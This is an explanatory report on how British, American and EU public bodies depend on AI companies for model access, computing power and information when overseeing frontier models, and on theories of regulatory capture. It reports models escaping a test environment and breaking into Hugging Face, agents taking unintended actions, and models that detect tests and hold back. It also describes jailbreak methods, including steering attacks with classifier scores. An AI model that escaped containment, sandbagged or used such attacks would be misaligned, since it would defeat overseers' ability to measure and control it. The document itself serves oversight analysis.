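# Government dependence on AI companies for the technical oversight of frontier models

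## What regulators need to know about frontier models, and who knows it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build them. Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to find out how dangerous these models are and whether the companies' precautions work. Staff of these bodies test models, study what companies tell them and advise ministers, and in the European Union they also enforce a law. But the companies own the models and the records of how they made them, and most people who know how to build such a model work for one of these companies or used to. A government therefore has to get much of what it needs to check a frontier model from the company that built it.

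### Frontier models and evaluations

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models, for regulatory purposes, as foundation models so capable that they could seriously endanger public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data, and others can adapt them to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous models include one that lets a non-expert design a biological or chemical weapon and one that evades human control through deception. The definition covers models that only might be dangerous because nobody can reliably predict which new ones will have such abilities. The paper therefore advises regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models might have them, and suggests a very large amount of training computation as a first rough sign of which models to watch. It concedes that the definition is too imprecise for a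 statute. Several contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so part of the vocabulary that regulators use came from inside the industry.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test of safeguards in which four specialists at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. To measure capability, the institute has asked models to carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Its staff also study whether models detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which would make every other result less trustworthy.

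American officials crash-test cars themselves, analyse the data and publish it, according to a comparison in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). They can do this because anyone can buy a car, whereas a frontier model is not for sale before its release, and even afterwards customers can usually only send it queries. Outside bodies can therefore evaluate a model before its public release, which is called pre-deployment testing, only if the company agrees or a law compels it. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with enough computers, including a government, can examine those without asking the company. But these open models are currently slightly behind closed ones. When the AI Security Institute compared the two on cyber tasks, recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months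 earlier.

### Three public bodies

Britain's body came first. The government announced an AI Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million of funding in April 2023, and by September, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* (2023), it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, a "startup inside government". That November, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced its successor, the AI Safety Institute, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. The New York Times traces the idea to a Downing Street meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It does research and advises government but has no regulatory power. It cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release, so it tests what companies agree to let it test.

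The AI Security Institute (AISI) has moved from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, though its website still listed the old department at the end of November 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced the move on 22 July, after the government of Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that month, decided to break up the science department and transfer its functions to other departments. Consistent with the move, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that Leung would step down as the institute's chief technology officer to become vice-chair. The institute now has a more direct line to the prime minister. It also shares a department with the officials responsible for spreading the use of AI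 through the public sector, which could discourage frank testing, though no evidence has yet emerged that it does.

The American counterpart has been renamed twice. Under President Biden, leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with a new unit of the Commerce Department, the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name matches President Trump's order of 29 September 2026, which, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISSI evaluates the safety and capabilities of advanced models and has a part in the administration's framework for testing them before deployment. The safety pact that Trump asked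 companies to join in September is voluntary, like the arrangement under Biden, and the administration has not explained how it will check compliance.

CAISSI formally remains in the Commerce Department, but it is unclear who directs it. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would answer to the president's science policy director and to the National Cyber Director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press (in a story carried by ABC News) that people at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had no permanent head at the time. Some critics fear that politics or the industry will influence its findings, while others expect that closeness to the president will bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

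The EU AI Office is the only regulator among the three. It is part of the European Commission, which created it in 2024 to oversee the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, including frontier models. Companies had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until a year later. Since then, the office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order corrections, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the same ceiling. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, as Stan (2026)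 reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

### Who learns each fact first

To judge a frontier model, a regulator needs to know what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, how the company trained it, how the company uses it internally, and what has gone wrong with it. The company starts out knowing more than the regulator about each of these, but the size of the gap varies considerably.

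Companies' information advantage is smallest for capabilities. The company can test a model before anyone else, but it does not know in advance what the model can do. Anderljung and colleagues stress that dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly and escape detection, so an outside tester with good access may find something the developer missed. The company still decides who gets access. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, which it withheld from the public for fear that the model could find and exploit security flaws in the world's networks. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. Until then, other governments had little information beyond Anthropic's own account.

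Outsiders can also learn a fair amount about safeguards, because anyone who can query a model can try to trick it. Academics in Italy used poetry to get bomb-related instructions out of one. AISI's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, and they share such results with the companies, which can then try to fix the problem. But outsiders don't see how many real users have already got past the safeguards, what those users then did, or which fixes the company considered and dropped.

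Training is harder still to observe from outside. Outsiders can learn little from the finished model about its training data, the methods its developers used or the problems they met. Britain's AI Security Institute therefore relies on what companies choose to tell it, and accounts differ on how much that is. The institute states that its collaborations with companies give it "privileged access to their development approaches", but The New York Times reported in May 2026 that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies discuss their safety methods but not how they train their models.

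Internal use of models has become a more pressing concern in the past year. A company can use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, and no customer or outside tester will see what it does there. AISI is most concerned about companies using models to build the next model. Its directors raised this in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to extracts in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), companies increasingly use AI to build its successors, and the prospect of self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Only the company can measure how far this has gone internally. A test just before release comes too late to catch it, since the internal use may have started long before.

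Governments often learn of incidents because a company has decided to report them. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company's blog post. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told the British Parliament about the summer's cases, in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. Narayan listed OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI among those that had reported incidents. AISI's report is a useful exception because a public body that runs agents learns first-hand how they go wrong, though not what happens inside a company.

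This situation is called information asymmetry, in which the company knows things about its model that the regulator needs to know and cannot easily find out. It differs from ignorance that companies and governments share. AISI's directors described shared ignorance when they wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. A legal demand for documents can make a company disclose what it knows, but filling gaps in what anyone knows requires research.

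### What governments draw from companies

Whether a government can do such research, or even judge a company's version of it, depends on its technical capacity: the staff, tools, computing power and access a public body needs to test a company's claims itself. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) gives a historical example of what happens without it. Early British laws protecting children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created an inspectorate, which at first had four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison fits the shortage of inspectors better than how they work, because a factory inspector who got inside could see children at the machines, while an inspector of frontier models can see little without the owner's help.

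That help comes in four forms: access to the model, computing power, people, and information on everything that testing cannot show. Britain is partly self-sufficient in computing power. Its AI Security Institute says it has priority use of public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. The institute can run its own experiments and open models on those machines, but it can run a closed model there only if the developer hands over the weights, so tests of closed models normally run on computers the developer controls. Governments also recruit people from companies. Leung, for instance, led OpenAI's governance team before joining the British government, and was one of the main contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation* while at the company.

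A government with enough money can buy computers and, with more difficulty, hire experts without depending on AI companies. But only the company that developed a closed model can provide access to it and the facts of its training and internal use. This dependence can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions drift towards the interests of the industry it oversees. Capture can happen without corruption, since officials who hear mainly the company's account of a problem may come to share its view of what is reasonable, and those who need its cooperation for future tests have a reason to avoid disputes over the current one.

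Defenders of frontier AI regulation present it as a democratic check on powerful companies. Sunak told The New York Times that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework" and that the job belongs to democratic institutions. The taskforce that preceded AISI had argued in 2023 that a "neutral third party" must develop the tests. By October 2026, the British debate had come to treat frontier AI as "also a question of democratic power", a phrase quoted in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026). Critics answer that a regulator cannot be such a check if it has to ask companies for the model, the facts and the expertise, because the companies can share less whenever they dislike its conclusions. European law partly meets this objection, since a company that refuses the AI Office risks a fine, but it does not resolve the harder problem of how officials who rely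 on a company's account can tell when something is missing from it.

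## How reliance on a company's information biases a regulator's decisions

Economists and political scientists had theories of regulatory capture long before frontier models existed. They attribute capture to material rewards, companies' control over what officials know, or a shared outlook between officials and companies. Some of these theories are precise enough to suggest how far a regulator should believe a company that is its only source of information.

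### Rewards, information and a shared outlook

The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of the theory of material reward in 1971. *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, explains that he treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries buy. The state can use its coercive power to subsidise an industry, keep out competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. In return, firms offer politicians campaign money, help in turning out voters and jobs for party members. Firms tend to offer more than the public does, because a rule that is worth a lot to a few firms costs each voter too little to be worth studying. Stigler thought it was pointless to lecture regulators about this, since they would act differently only if there were a change in who supports and rewards them.

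Callander (2025) argues in *Regulating AI* that officials need to learn which rules AI needs before the industry is strong enough to resist them. Officials learn mainly by watching companies put AI to use, but as that use grows, the industry also gains money and jobs that help it oppose the rules.

*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews theoretical models with three tiers: politicians at the top, an agency in the middle and a firm at the bottom. The agency has influence because it can learn things about the firm that the politicians cannot see, and the firm benefits if the agency withholds them. Frontier AI adds a second information gap, between the agency and the firm. Ministers rely on a body such as AISI to tell them about AI models, and AISI relies on companies for part of what it tells ministers. The review also covers lobbying through information, coercive pressure and officials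 who move between government and industry.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) distinguishes two things officials may lack: expertise, which a government can hire, and knowledge of how a particular company uses its technology and weighs its choices, which even an expert cannot get from outside the company. Dickinson's example is California's 2018 consumer privacy law. Legislators passed it quickly to head off a ballot initiative, relying partly on wording and guidance from industry lobbyists. The officials who later wrote the detailed rules depended on companies to explain what those rules would do. Dickinson accuses nobody of bad faith and grants that the law expanded users' rights. Dickinson opposes most technology-specific legislation and treats the episode as a reason for restraint, but someone who wanted stricter rules could accept the same account of how the companies' explanations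 came to shape the law.

In a chapter on financial regulation in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak introduced the term "cultural capture" for influence through a shared outlook. Kwak argued that regulators tend to favour the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people they know socially. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that capture often arises "almost sociologically", through ordinary contact, and that regulators in complex technical fields find it hard not to defer to the firms' expertise. Cultural capture is the hardest form to detect because an official who adopts a company's view of a risk may have absorbed it from admired colleagues or heard a good argument for it, and the decision looks the same either way.

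### What a biased adviser can credibly tell

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model of control by information. Suppose that a frontier model's true risk is a number m, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The company knows m and the regulator does not. The company sends a message that is free to send and that the regulator cannot check, which economists call cheap talk. The regulator then chooses how strictly to treat the model, y, and loses (y − m)², so large mistakes are disproportionately harmful. The company also wants to avoid a disaster, but it bears most of the cost of restrictions and only part of the harm, so it prefers slightly milder treatment than the risk warrants, y = m − 0.1.

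The company cannot report m and expect the regulator to believe it. If the regulator took its figures at face value, a company with a risk of 0.5 would report 0.4. A regulator who foresaw this would add 0.1 to every figure, the company would subtract more, and exact figures would soon carry no information. Crawford and Sobel proved that only vague statements can be credible. The scale splits into a few ranges, and the company truthfully reveals only which one contains m.

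With a bias of 0.1 there can be at most two ranges, so the company has in effect two messages, a reassurance and a warning. Call the boundary between them c. After a reassurance the regulator knows only that m lies between 0 and c, and the best response is the midpoint, c/2. After a warning the best response is (1 + c)/2. For both messages to be honest, a company exactly at the boundary must be indifferent between them, so its preferred treatment, c − 0.1, must lie halfway between the two responses:

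c − 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 0.25

This gives c = 0.7, with responses of 0.35 and 0.85. A company whose model has a risk of 0.75 would like a response of 0.65, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so the company gives the warning.

Within a range of width w, the average squared error is w²/12. The regulator's expected loss is therefore (0.7 × 0.7² + 0.3 × 0.3²)/12, or about 0.031. Without advice, the regulator would always choose 0.5 and have an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. Biased advice is therefore much better than none, but reassurance is much vaguer than a warning. The average squared error is 0.041 after reassurance and 0.0075 after a warning.

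*Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) derives the general rule that each range is narrower than the one below it by four times the bias. A third range is possible only when the bias is below 1/12. With two ranges, the boundary is at 0.5 plus twice the bias, so at a bias of 0.25 it reaches 1 and the warning disappears. At that bias or higher, nothing the company tells the regulator is credible. Communication may fail even at lower biases, because if the regulator ignores every message, the company has no reason to choose its messages carefully. The best outcome for a regulator who interprets advice from a company with a bias of 0.1 is 0.031.

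The regulator's own test is more useful than the company's report if the test's results are right on average and the variance of its errors is below 0.031. That variance allows a typical error of almost 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a fairly crude test can be more useful than a report from a company that knows the exact answer.

A third option is to let the company decide. It would choose m − 0.1 every time, and the regulator's loss would be only 0.01. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024) notes that delegation can achieve outcomes that cheap talk cannot, because the regulator no longer has to draw inferences from the company's message. The table compares the regulator's expected loss under each approach (y can be negative, which can represent relaxing existing rules).

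| How the regulator decides | Company's bias 0.05 | Bias 0.1 | Bias 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without any advice | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| By interpreting the company's unverifiable advice | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| By letting the company decide | 0.0025 | 0.010 | 0.0625 |
| By its own test, with a typical error of 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

So a regulator can have sound reasons to defer without being lazy or corrupt. A regulator that interprets the company's messages sceptically is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient, but its mean response is 0.5, the same as the mean risk. A regulator that defers makes smaller errors, but they are all lenient. In the model, too much strictness and an equal excess of leniency are equally bad, so the loss from deferring is only 0.01. If leniency towards a dangerous AI model can end in catastrophe, the loss from constant leniency is far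 greater. Deference also requires the regulator to know that the company's bias is small, and the company may be its only source for that.

In this model, cultural capture means that the regulator comes to share the company's view and also aims for m − 0.1. The two no longer conflict, so the company can report m exactly, but every decision is still 0.1 too lenient by the public's standard. Frank and friendly relations between a testing body and a company are therefore weak evidence of good oversight, because they could mean either that the company has nothing to hide or that officials have stopped disagreeing with it.

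### Asking about several risks, or several companies

Real regulators ask about more than one number, which can help them get honest answers. In an example that Wolitzky takes from later work, a seller who cares only about making a sale can still credibly tell a buyer which of two goods is better, because either sale pays the same. This advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain. By analogy, a company that dislikes all restrictions equally could honestly tell officials that its model is more worrying in hacking than in biology. Officials could then trust the company more about which risk to examine than about how serious the risks are. Wolitzky doubts that the result is robust, because even a slight private preference for one answer might determine what the adviser recommends.

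Consulting several companies helps a regulator most when they know the same facts. The regulator can then compare their accounts and, if they conflict, choose a response that all the companies dislike, which gives each a reason to tell the truth. OpenAI and Anthropic can both comment on whether a published safety technique works, but neither knows what happened in the other's last training run, so the regulator has only one company's account of each run.

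Competition can also make companies' advice less useful. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) models a regulator who must approve an innovation before anyone can sell it, when only the firms know how it would turn out. Newcomers earn nothing without approval, so they recommend it whether the innovation is good or bad, and the regulator learns little from them. The established firm profits from the existing market, so it has some reason to warn against a bad innovation, but it supports a good one only if it expects to win the new market itself. With more competitors, it expects to win less often, so the regulator receives a credible case for approval less often. If the regulator cares mainly about avoiding harm, the chance of approval falls towards zero as the number of competitors grows.

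The bias in this case is towards too much caution. Callander and Li's historical example is FM radio in the 1930s. The dominant broadcaster, RCA, told the American regulator that FM would interfere with existing AM networks and with television, and the resulting restrictions held the technology back for well over a decade. Callander and Li explain such cases without assuming corruption or capture. They name AI as an application, but their theory fits frontier models only loosely. In the theory, an innovation stays off the market until the regulator approves it, whereas AISI cannot hold up a release. The theory also leaves out hard evidence that a regulator could check.

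### When the regulator can check

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, studied companies that can withhold information but cannot lie, because the regulator can verify whatever they show. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) treats this assumption as one end of a continuum, with cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, at the other. Real companies usually fall between the two, since a lie may lead to a fine or damage their reputation.

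If a company wants the mildest possible treatment whatever the risk, its unverifiable advice on a single question of how strict to be is worthless. But if it has a measurement of the risk, m, that the regulator can check, it ends up revealing everything, even though its interests conflict completely with the regulator's. If no company showed its measurement, the regulator would assume the average risk, 0.5, so any company with a lower figure would do better to show it. Once those companies have done so, the regulator infers that the silent ones have a risk between 0.5 and 1 and treats them as if it were 0.75, so companies between 0.5 and 0.75 show theirs too. This repeats until only the companies with the very highest risk have nothing to gain by disclosing, and the regulator can infer their risk from their silence.

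The regulator's ability to verify information therefore matters more than the amount a company discloses. In the cheap-talk model, a company with a bias of 0.1 could submit a thousand pages, and the regulator would still learn only whether m was above or below 0.7. A single figure that the regulator could check would reveal m. Long reports can even leave the regulator worse informed if they hide that the results were selected. A company that runs 20 evaluations and publishes the five most reassuring has not lied, and each result may hold up when checked. The regulator will treat the silence about the other 15 as bad news only if it knows they exist. A reliable list of the tests a company has run may therefore be more useful than a detailed account of the ones it chose to publish.

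For frontier models, the disclosure result applies best to capabilities and safeguards, which outsiders can test. Claims about training and internal use are closer to cheap talk, unless the regulator can inspect the records. A company with a modest bias gains from submitting to a credible test. In the worked example, its expected loss is 0.041 when the regulator can't verify its claims and 0.01 when the regulator knows the truth. This may partly explain why companies cooperate voluntarily. The incentive is weakest for a company that expects a bad result and believes that the regulator will otherwise assume an average one, which is also the case where oversight matters most.

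### When the company does not know

In all these models, the company knows the risk, but a frontier developer can miss dangerous capabilities in its own AI model. Hadfield and Clark point out in *Regulatory Markets* (2026) that developers release general-purpose tools they cannot test in every use. Clark works at Anthropic, so this is partly an admission by a company insider.

The disclosure result is considerably weaker when a company may not know its own risk. Suppose there is an even chance that the company in the last example never measured m, and that a company cannot prove it has not measured. Some companies are now silent because they have nothing to report, so the unravelling stops early. Companies with a measured risk below about 0.59 show their results, and those with worse results keep quiet. The regulator cannot distinguish the latter from companies that never measured, so it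 treats every silent company as if its risk were about 0.59, including one that knows its risk is 0.95. Even if nine companies in ten have measured, the figure rises only to about 0.76.

A company can also choose what to find out. *Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei, 2015) studies an adviser who must spend resources to gather information before giving advice, and proves that in a general setting the adviser passes on everything it has learned. The adviser's bias instead affects what it chooses to learn. In a version with a uniform risk and squared losses, as in the example above, the adviser can be more precise when recommending what it prefers. An AI company's reassurances could then be more precise than its warnings. Because such a company's reports would be honest, a regulator would have to look for bias in its research programme by examining which dangers it investigated,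 how thoroughly, and which it left alone.

Demanding documents from a company can discourage it from testing its models. If it must hand over every test result, it has less reason to run a test that might go badly, because without a result it can say it didn't know about the problem. Requiring particular tests removes that excuse, but the regulator has to know which tests to require.

Honest error may also matter more than bias. If the company's own estimate of m has a typical error of 0.2, a truthful report leaves the regulator with an expected loss of 0.04. That is more than the 0.031 it loses when a company that knows m exactly is strategically vague. Where the science of measuring risk is poor, independent research is worth paying for even if the regulator trusts the company completely.

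### Whether AI is prone to capture, and how one would know

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. Metcalf says that safety rules have broad support among researchers, politicians and the public, and warns that powerful organisations can use such rules to enrich themselves unjustly. Dickinson draws on this argument and identifies three conditions that make AI susceptible to capture: rapid innovation, information asymmetry and the concentration of resources in a few firms. These conditions reinforce one another, because what officials learn quickly goes out of date and they have to keep going back to the same few companies for more.

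The harms Metcalf has in mind include rules that protect large companies from smaller rivals, so a captured regulator might be either too strict or too lenient. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, makes a similar case by comparing AI safety advocates to the Baptists in the old story of Baptists and bootleggers. Both groups wanted Sunday sales of alcohol banned, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers for profit. The opposite complaint, that industry pressure leaves the public with too little protection, is at least as common.

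There is plenty of evidence that the industry tries to influence policy. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a paper from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, examined 100 articles published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. It found 249 cases that fit one of 27 patterns of corporate capture. The count shows how often reports of these events describe such conduct, but not how many decisions that conduct changed.

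Sceptics object to this step. In his review of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Philip Wallach relays the complaint of its editors, Moss and Carpenter, that most people who allege capture never make a precise causal claim. Under the book's definition, capture occurs only when regulation consistently or repeatedly serves the industry instead of the public because of the industry's own intent and action. In their conclusion, Moss and Carpenter write that compelling evidence no longer supports the more extreme diagnoses and that capture varies in degree.

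Stigler's own evidence shows how hard the causal claim is to establish. He found that American states where railways carried freight over shorter distances set tighter weight limits for trucks, which competed with railways on short routes. He inferred that the railways had influenced the rules. But Carrigan and Coglianese report that legislators concerned only with safety might have set the same limits, because freight travels further in thinly populated states, where heavy trucks also endanger fewer people. They add that Stigler assumed a conflict between private and public interests without establishing it, and that his theory did not fit well with the deregulation and the new environmental and consumer rules of the 1970s, many of which industry opposed.

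The same difficulty arises whenever an AI regulator agrees with a company. To prove capture, a critic needs an independent view of what the public interest required, and evidence that the company's efforts moved the decision away from it. Both are scarce when the company holds most of the facts. But by the stricter definition, much of the harm described in this section is not capture. Even a regulator who is honest, sceptical and fully aware of the company's bias incurs the loss of 0.031. A reasonably accurate independent test would reduce that loss, but restrictions on gifts, lobbying or officials' later employment would not.

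## Model access and computing power that companies supply by consent

In Britain and the United States, even an independent test of a closed model needs the company's consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI's whole approach depends on seeing the leading models before release. The company must also agree to the terms of the test, including which version the testers get, when and for how long, how much of its inner workings they may see, what they must keep secret and what they may publish. Each of these terms can change what a government learns.

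### One test from start to finish

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such test. The company already had a voluntary agreement with AISI. In May 2025 the institute began attacking the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. The work continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and the August release of GPT-5. OpenAI's own policies defined biological misuse, so the company set the standard the testers used to judge whether a safeguard had failed.

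The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat the safeguards for almost any forbidden question. OpenAI gave them prototypes of safeguards it had not yet released, its internal guidance on biological misuse, and "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack some of the usual guardrails. The testers could also read the reasoning of the monitors, separate models that scan conversations for signs of misuse. OpenAI switched off individual protections so that the testers could attack one part of the system at a time, and it suspended the account bans that would have interrupted them.

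In repeated rounds, AISI attacked a prototype and OpenAI strengthened it, with meetings about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining the classifiers that detect dangerous content. OpenAI does not say how many reports led to no change.

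OpenAI published its account on 12 September 2025, a month after GPT-5 came out. In it, OpenAI reported the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) view that the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger. AISI's own post, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, is only a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' websites for details. The public therefore heard the British government's verdict on OpenAI's safeguards from OpenAI. The verdict may well be right, and testers have a good reason not to publish a working jailbreak. But outsiders cannot tell from these accounts which weaknesses remained, or whether AISI would have chosen the same emphasis.

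OpenAI decided which systems AISI could attack, although it built new configurations in response to the institute's results. Its product plans also shaped the timetable, but the company says the collaboration was not tied to any single launch. AISI chose the attacks. This arrangement gave the testers considerable influence within the company's limits because their work was useful to OpenAI.

### What each level of access can reveal

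Testers distinguish three levels of model access. Black-box access means sending queries and reading the answers, as a customer does. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal computations, and sometimes details of its training. Grey-box access covers everything in between.

| Level | What testers get | What they can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries and answers | That a model can do something, or that a safeguard fails | Whether a refusal conceals an ability, and why an attack failed |
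| Grey-box | Versions without safeguards, classifier scores, design documents | What the model does when it does not refuse, and which layer of protection fails | How the company trained the model, and abilities it does not show when asked |
| White-box | Weights, internal computations, sometimes training details | Whether further training brings out a hidden ability, and whether the model registers internally that it is being tested | Anything the company does not record or hand over, such as its internal uses of the model |

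The limits of black-box access are clearest when a model refuses a request. If it declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it is incapable of explaining or only trained to refuse. The difference matters because someone may later find a jailbreak, or steal the weights and remove the safeguards. Testers can quickly settle much of the question with a helpful-only version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse.

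Grey-box access also makes the search for weaknesses faster. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave both governments' testers direct access to its classifiers' scores. The scores show testers when a new wording brings an attack slightly closer to passing the classifier, even if it is still blocked, so they can continue in that direction. Anthropic also supplied models at several levels of protection, from none to full, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. It shared descriptions of its safeguards and a record of known vulnerabilities as well.

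Such help makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI notes that real attackers do not have these tools, so AISI may use them to find weaknesses that few criminals would discover. But finding no weakness is far more reassuring when the testers knew how the defences worked.

Neither company lists model weights among the things it supplied. A model that recognises a test may hold back, and a tester who sees only its output may mistake this for inability. With the weights, the tester could train the model a little further on the task, and a sudden large improvement would suggest that it had been holding back. Access to the weights would not settle every case, because methods for reading a model's internal computations are still immature. Companies also have a strong reason not to share the weights, since anyone who steals them has the model.

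*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) argues that public bodies should be directly involved in grey-box and white-box tests, because the information is sensitive and companies' claims are expensive to verify. Under its proposal, private evaluators could run black-box tests with public oversight. The argument draws on nine auditing regimes, most of them American, in industries such as aviation and finance, where governments tend to audit directly if the risks are severe and uncertain. The study is better evidence of current practice than for its recommendations, because it did not measure whether the audits worked.

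### Which version, and when

A model's name can cover several versions. Developers save copies, called checkpoints or snapshots, as they train and adjust a model. An outside tester who gets an early checkpoint has more time to influence the product but may be testing a version that customers will never use.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested pre-release snapshots of two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, to find out whether they would sabotage safety research if the company used them for it. Early testing is especially important here because a company may use a model in its own research well before releasing it. In April 2026, AISI also reported that Mythos Preview had completed the institute's 32-step simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. A newer checkpoint completed it in six of ten a month later, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber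 capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time. Testers would need about 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 30% from one of 60% by the usual statistical standard. The second attack is better evidence. A government that had tested only the first checkpoint might have reported, accurately, that Mythos could not complete that attack, and the report would have been out of date within weeks.

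### What Britain and the companies exchange

The AI Security Institute (AISI) works with the leading developers under separate voluntary agreements. Anthropic says its agreement began as consultations and grew into continuing access at various stages of model development, with daily contact at critical times. AISI has also signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Such memoranda set out what each side intends to do, and a company that backs out risks its reputation and its relations with the government.

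Companies benefit from the testing, so they have a selfish reason to keep inviting government testers. One jailbreak that the testers found led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of merely blocking the attack. AISI and its American counterpart employ security and weapons specialists whom a company would struggle to hire, and have access to government knowledge of real threats.

That reason is strongest when the testers' findings improve the product. A test of safeguards gives the company a list of faults to repair. The company gains much less from a test that might persuade ministers to restrict a model. Companies are therefore likely to give more access for tests of safeguards, which both 2025 accounts mainly describe. Anthropic's agreement to the sabotage tests is a partial counterexample, because those tests concern its own conduct as well as its customers'.

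### American agreements and the executive order

In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), said the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes an early result, the two institutes' joint test of a model that OpenAI released that December.

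The Trump administration kept these arrangements but renegotiated them. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson told Axios that those with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let the center evaluate models before and after release, let officials from other agencies take part, and allow testing in classified facilities. Developers "frequently" give the center models whose safeguards are reduced or absent. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The announcement also makes the center the industry's main point of contact in government, a role that may conflict with judging the industry's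 products.

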